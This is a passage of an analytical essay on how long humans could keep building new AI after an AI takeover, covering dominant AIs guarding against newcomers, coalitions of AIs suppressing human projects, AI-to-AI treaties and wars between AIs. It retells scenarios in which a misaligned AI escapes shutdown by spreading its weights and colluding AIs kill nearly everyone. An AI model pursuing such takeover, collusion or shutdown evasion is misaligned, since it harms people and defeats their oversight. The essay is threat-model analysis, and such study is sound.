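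After a takeover, both people and the dominant AI could have a reason to strike early. People would see the AI growing stronger every month, and the AI might fear that people were about to build another as strong as itself. If it expected to be safe within a few months, it could guard itself and wait, but it would have more reason to attack first if it expected the danger to last for decades.

Some disputes are hard to settle because the deal itself would shift power. Goldstein's example is a dispute over whether AI may improve itself, since letting it improve a little would make it a little more powerful. The same problem would arise if people asked a dominant AI to let them develop a new AI. Even a small project could give them enough power to demand a larger one.

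AI might make some promises easier to keep. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who disagree could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give them enough military power to do it. But people would have to trust that the enforcer had the agreed goals. People who had just lost control of one AI would have good reason to doubt that, especially if they could not check the enforcer without the leader's help.

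Goldstein's model is meant for AI with roughly human-level power. It does not apply when one side is vastly stronger, for much the same reason people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. People's ability to bargain would therefore probably fade as the window closed, unless the AI still needed their labour. Any lasting protection would have to take a form that the leader could not later undo.

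### Guarding without end

A dominant AI might have to guard itself forever if its power levelled off, or it chose to stop improving, before newcomers became harmless. Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that a ruling institution would rely on a weaker kind of AI because its goals were more stable. The institution would then have to prevent everyone else from building the stronger kind.

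Whether any power could last that long is disputed. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that the idea of societies staying stable for billions of years was one of the weakest parts of his case for this century's importance. Finnveden and colleagues have since argued in more detail that an institution run by AI could pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it started with uncontested military and economic dominance.

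They argue that such an institution could avoid most of what has brought down human governments. It would not age, although this may matter less than it seems, because an analysis they cite by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A bigger advantage is that it could produce enough loyal AIs to do every essential job, so it would not depend on soldiers or officials who might change sides.

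To keep its goals from changing, the institution could store them in many places and correct errors in the copies. It could also consult fresh copies of its original AI before important decisions, and let many slightly different AIs vote on what to do. It could avoid new ideas that seemed likely to change its goals, and in the extreme case stop scientific progress altogether.

Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would need to stop outsiders from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. Even after new projects on Earth had stopped being a threat, a group that got far enough away could become one by building up its own industry and AI for centuries before the institution noticed.

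A 99% chance of lasting a million years would require a risk of failure of no more than about one in a hundred million per year. Achieving this may take fewer resources than it seems. If people started one project a year, and eight watchers each missed a project one time in ten, all eight would miss it only once in a hundred million times, provided that their mistakes were independent.

The weakest part of that calculation is its assumption that the watchers fail independently. Eight copies of the same AI might all overlook the same thing, and adding more copies would not help. If a newcomer had a one-in-a-million chance each year of finding a fatal blind spot shared by all the watchers, the leader would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Using different kinds of AI as watchers would reduce this danger, but some of them might develop goals of their own.

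Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that an AI institution could preserve information and defend itself against outsiders on Earth. They are less sure that it could keep its own AIs loyal, because nobody can rule out every way goals might drift. Even so, they think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, if no alien civilisation interferes.

Finnveden and colleagues start with an institution that already dominates the world and can make any number of reliable AIs. A dominant AI might have neither advantage in its first years. They suggest that a ruler could begin with enough security to last a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. But at a constant 1% annual risk of losing power, the ruler would have only an even chance of lasting 69 years.

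## Several powerful AIs at once

An AI can shut out new projects everywhere only if nobody else is strong enough to protect them, and a slow takeoff makes that less likely. In a short essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two reasons why a slow takeoff, which they define as lasting years or decades, would tend to leave several powerful AIs. Companies that develop AI commercially will probably license copies of it for many uses, and competitors will have time to catch up. The second reason fits Christiano's picture of a leader among near-equals.

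Licensing may add fewer independent AIs than it seems to, because a million copies of one model could share the same goals and act together. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" will decide almost everything.

Open-weight models could add a few more powerful AIs. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argued in 2025 that these models would not be an effective check on a superintelligence, because they were a year or two behind and takeoff might last no longer than that. This year the average lag has been about four months. If it stayed at four months, an open-weight follower would be two-thirds of the way through a one-year takeoff when the leader finished. But companies may stop releasing their best weights once AI becomes very good at hacking.

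If there were several powerful AIs, stopping every new AI project would mean acting in places that other AIs defend. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) considers what a law-abiding AI could do about a dangerous rival. An AI police force could act only in its own country, and only after someone had broken a law. An AI army could act abroad, but other states might treat that as an act of war. A misaligned AI could ignore the law, but it would still risk retaliation.

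Suppose three AIs each control a third of the world's chips and two of them ban new human projects. The third AI's chips would still be enough for about a hundred projects of 65,000 chips each. Whether anyone could use those chips depends on how the AIs treat one another. They might restrain one another, join forces against newcomers or fight. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that interactions like these can settle into any of several stable patterns, not necessarily a good one.

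### A balance of power

In a balance of power, the AIs have different goals and none can destroy or control the others. Wu doubts that reaching superintelligence first would be enough to upset such a balance. The first superintelligence might not know about secret projects, and AIs only slightly less capable might be able to resist it. Breakthroughs also take time to turn into power. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in July 1945. During such a delay, rivals can make similar discoveries from the same published science. They also only need enough technology to block the leader, which Wu thinks usually takes less time than achieving dominance.

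Much of Wu's case depends on that last claim, and Wu offers little evidence for it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, by contrast, think defence probably takes longer than attack. AI researchers might also shorten a seven-year interval to months. Wu's argument is more convincing for a slow takeoff, in which rivals would have time to answer each of the leader's breakthroughs.

When powerful AIs balance one another, each is mainly a threat to the others, which makes people potential allies. Wu suggests that an AI might protect people just to keep a rival from benefiting from their destruction, and that people could quietly grow stronger in the meantime. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining a coalition.

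Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, adds an economic reason for restraint. Imagine an AI that no government can punish. It can take everything its people produce, or take less so that they stay. If it takes everything, some of them move their production to a rival AI's territory. Let *S* be its income in a year when it takes everything, *T* its yearly income if it takes less, and *s* its yearly income after people have left. Let δ be how much it values next year's income relative to this year's. Restraint pays if

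δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 10, restraint is the better choice for any AI with a δ of at least 0.44, a threshold that a system that expects to last should easily meet. If people can take less with them, so that *s* is 50, the minimum δ rises to 0.8. The argument applies only to people who can move and who produce something the AI wants. Chip engineers might qualify, but many other people would not.

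If the AIs balance each other, new human projects remain possible, and one of the AIs might even help them. A newcomer too weak to threaten any of the AIs alone could still matter as an ally. Suppose two AIs are equally powerful, and one gains an ally with 5% of its own power. Under the earlier formula based on the ratio of the two sides' strength, the allied AI's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to about 51% if *m* is 1. If *m* is 10, so that small differences matter a lot, the chance rises to about 62%, even though the newcomer would have no realistic chance against either AI by itself.

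Unequal growth could end the balance even if the AIs start out equally powerful. If one AI doubles its power every three months and another every four, the first is twice as powerful after a year and four times as powerful after two. If both grow ten times more slowly, those gaps take ten and twenty years to appear, which gives the weaker AI more time to find allies or copy what the stronger one is doing.

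### A coalition against newcomers

Several AIs could instead agree to keep newcomers out. People would then face something close to a single dominant AI, and the coalition's joint lead would determine how long the window lasted. The blog Bayesian Investor summarises Yudkowsky's worry that equally powerful AIs might respect checks and balances among themselves but treat humans the way an unchecked government would.

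If several powerful AIs pooled their power, the window would shorten only a little. Three equal AIs have three times the power of one, which is worth about 1.6 doublings. If each would need nine doublings on its own to get out of newcomers' reach, the coalition would need between seven and eight. A bigger change is that people would lose their refuge, because no AI would shelter a project that the others wanted to stop. The coalition would still have to keep enforcing its ban until its joint lead was large enough.

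The powerful AIs have a strong shared interest in suppressing newcomers, since a newcomer might take something from each of them. But any one of them might do better by secretly sponsoring a newcomer. Suppose three AIs each hold a third of the resources, and one of them helps people build a new AI, hoping this ally will raise its share to a half. If the other two find out in time, the sponsor loses everything. On average, it gains only if the chance of discovery is below a third. If there is also a 20% chance that the newcomer turns on the sponsor and takes everything it has, the chance of discovery must be below about a sixth.

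A member that has fallen behind has more reason to risk sponsoring a newcomer. If its share is only 10% and a successful newcomer would raise it to 30%, sponsorship is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is above 58%, even if the danger of betrayal is the same. The weakest member is therefore the most likely to break the coalition, and fast, uneven growth would soon leave some member much weaker than the others.

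The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a similar scenario. The United States orders the shutdown of a misaligned AI called Agent-4, but a copy that China has stolen escapes and spreads its weights around the world. It offers help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen begin to use it. Spreading copies of itself avoids most of the risk of betrayal, because the copies share its goals.

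### How AIs might enforce an agreement

AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, describes a settlement between an American AI and a Chinese one, both misaligned. The Chinese AI recognises that the American one is doing what it would do itself, and in early 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each encourages its own country to build weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

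The deal in the story enforces itself, though the story is no evidence that real AIs would reach such a deal. Both sides gradually hand over their computers to the new AI, which is bound to the agreement. Suppose the two sides are equal and one cheats when the handover is 30% complete. It has 70% of its own computers left and has to fight the other 30% plus everything on the other side, so it is outnumbered 130 to 70. Hiding a data centre is also risky, because the cheater's own converted computers would help look for it.

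This protection is weakest at the start. When only 5% of the computers have been handed over, a cheater is outnumbered by just 105 to 95. A side that began twice as strong as the other would outnumber its opponents until a quarter of the handover was complete. The AIs, especially unequal ones, would need some other way to trust each other early in the handover.

In the 2026 scenario, the new AI has to run on special chips, which take nearly a year to manufacture in sufficient numbers. Until they are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing and try to keep hidden computing below 5%. They ban AI development at first and later replace the ban with a speed limit. The scenario's author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, but found the version in which it holds easier to model. Kokotajlo, who advised on the scenario, thought its events were a bit too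 fast and too optimistic.

AIs might also be able to make promises that people cannot. Astral Codex Ten suggests that they could edit each other's weights so that both wanted to comply with a treaty. Each side would still have to make sure that the other had not kept an unedited copy.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more doubtful about bargains between AIs. The stronger side may attack later anyway, and each AI has private information about its own strength and reason to misrepresent it. Secrecy helps maintain a balance of power, because AIs that do not know who is ahead are less inclined to attack, but it harms a coalition, because they also find it harder to agree on how much each should get. Inspections could settle how much each gets, but they might also show one side that it would win a war.

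A coalition that held together would not necessarily destroy the people under it. In Thompson's model, people who cannot leave are still worth preserving if they produce less after losing everything, and the condition for restraint is the same as before. If δ is 0.95 and the other numbers are unchanged, taking 60 a year forever is worth 1,200 to the coalition, while taking everything at once and 10 a year afterwards is worth 290.

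But people in the model cannot use what they keep to build a rival AI. We can add a yearly chance that they do and the coalition loses everything. If taking everything from people would remove that danger, restraint remains the better choice until the chance reaches about 17% a year. This threshold assumes that human output is worth a great deal to the AIs. If robots could produce the same things more cheaply, a much smaller risk would end the restraint.

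### Open conflict

AIs at war with one another have less attention to spare for people, because an enemy that could win next month matters more than a human project that might succeed in three years. Speed and resources decide such a conflict, and chips used to guard against new human projects can't be used against the enemy. Wu thinks people could use the distraction to recover some of their strength.

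War between AIs could also make people more of a target. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans first to get an advantage over the other in the race for resources. The paper also conjectures that a single AI with reason to seize power could destabilise a whole system of AIs. This conjecture extends a result about one AI and one group of humans, and nobody has proved it for several AIs. Christiano's exception for weak AIs, which might kill most people to win a conflict, also applies here.

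An AI that could lose its territory at any moment also has less reason to care what people there will produce next year. Thompson argues that people could respond by producing only what they need for themselves until an AI paid them in advance. That could work if the AI needed the goods and could wait for them, but it would work less well in a war that lasted only weeks, or against an AI that wanted the land rather than the output.

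The window might stay open throughout the war because nobody has the resources to close it. It might also close by accident, if the war destroyed the chip factories or killed the people who knew how to run them. If one AI won, it alone would have to deal with new human projects, perhaps with much less power than before the war. A winner that had lost three-quarters of its power, while people's potential was unharmed, would need two extra doublings to get beyond their reach. That would take two years if its power doubled yearly, or two months if it doubled monthly.

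A fast takeoff would probably make a war shorter and more likely. Astral Codex Ten points out that the first to get superintelligence has a strong incentive to use it right away, and that anyone who expects to come second has a strong incentive to disrupt the race before the leader gets there. In a slower and more even contest, the fighting could drag on without a winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein regard this as the main danger of a multipolar outcome, since humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of the war.

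### Whether people are safer with several AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless prefer several AIs to one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will be. Humanity would then have powerful advocates, and might also find allies among the other AIs.

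The argument works best if there are many AIs and each has an independent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 65% with ten AIs but only 27% with three. With three, an aligned AI would have to save humanity more than a third of the time for the multipolar outcome to be safer, unless people could also survive without an aligned AI. If all the companies used similar training methods, their AIs might be aligned or misaligned together, and having more of them would help very little.

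Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that having more projects makes it harder for humanity to hold back from building dangerous AI, and harder to detect and disable any that appears. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is unclear whether multipolar outcomes are good overall, but they see some advantages. In the short term, such outcomes would probably preserve something closer to today's balance of power, which would give people more time to work on safety. The world would also be less exposed to the failure of any single AI, including one that acted cooperatively only until it was strong enough to stop behaving well.

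Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, is much more pessimistic in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. Herd assumes that researchers succeed in making AI follow its owners' orders. In a fairly slow takeoff, the first owners would find it difficult and dangerous to stop everyone else from building AI, so they would probably not try. AIs able to improve themselves would then spread until somebody ordered one to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would gain from cooperating. Here there are many players and only one round, so nobody can punish a betrayal. The most ruthless owner is likely to attack first, while more ethical ones hesitate.

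The danger grows with the number of owners. If each has an independent 1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 9% with nine owners and about 63% with a hundred. Herd notes that the world has avoided nuclear war so far, but with only nine nuclear powers. After discussing the essay with readers, Herd thought humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, "but not indefinitely" unless they found new ways to coordinate. Herd hopes the first governments to see superhuman AI will agree to a worldwide moratorium, use their AI to enforce it and share the benefits.

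One commenter objected that Herd's premises conflict. If the first AI to attack can win, the first owners should also be able to stop the spread of AI. But if stopping the spread is too hard, even a successful attacker can't prevent someone from building a new AI that displaces it. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent people might put it off until someone worse acted. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the problem depend on what AI's owners are willing to do rather than on what AI can do. It also means a victory of the kind Herd fears would last only if the winner could keep suppressing new projects.

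Better defences might provide more time. Barten and Martin propose several layers of defence, but warn that an attacker might need to win in only one area, such as cybersecurity or biology. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether attack or defence will have the advantage. In a comment on their article, Herd estimates that such defences would improve safety for months to years, but thinks they would fail against a true superintelligence.

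Much of the disagreement depends on how often a world with several AIs would go to war. In the thought experiment, a single AI carries a one-time 90% risk of catastrophe. A multipolar world would reach the same cumulative risk after 114 years if the yearly risk were 2%, and after 22 years if it were 10%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for a multipolar world is therefore easier to defend if the yearly risk falls over time, for instance because the AIs reach an agreement that protects people. If powerful AI keeps spreading to new owners, the risk is more likely to rise.

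### What "indefinitely" can mean

When several AIs share power, the window for new human AI projects might never close. This could happen if the AIs stopped improving at similar levels of power, none could overpower the others, and at least one always had a reason to let people build new AIs. People could then remain able to build an AI with power close to that of the existing ones for as long as the arrangement lasted.

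The window could also open only when the balance between the AIs breaks. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one AI defeats the rest. The balance then lasts 20 years on average, with an even chance that it ends within the first 13 or 14. If it has survived for 20 years, the expected wait is still another 20, so its age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. After the balance breaks, the winner still has to get beyond the reach of newcomers, which takes another nine months or nine years in the earlier examples.

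Wu claims only that competition between AIs could be stable for a long time, not forever. A coalition might also be temporary. If its members blocked new projects for fifty years without getting far enough ahead, and then stopped cooperating, people who still had the knowledge and equipment could start building again.
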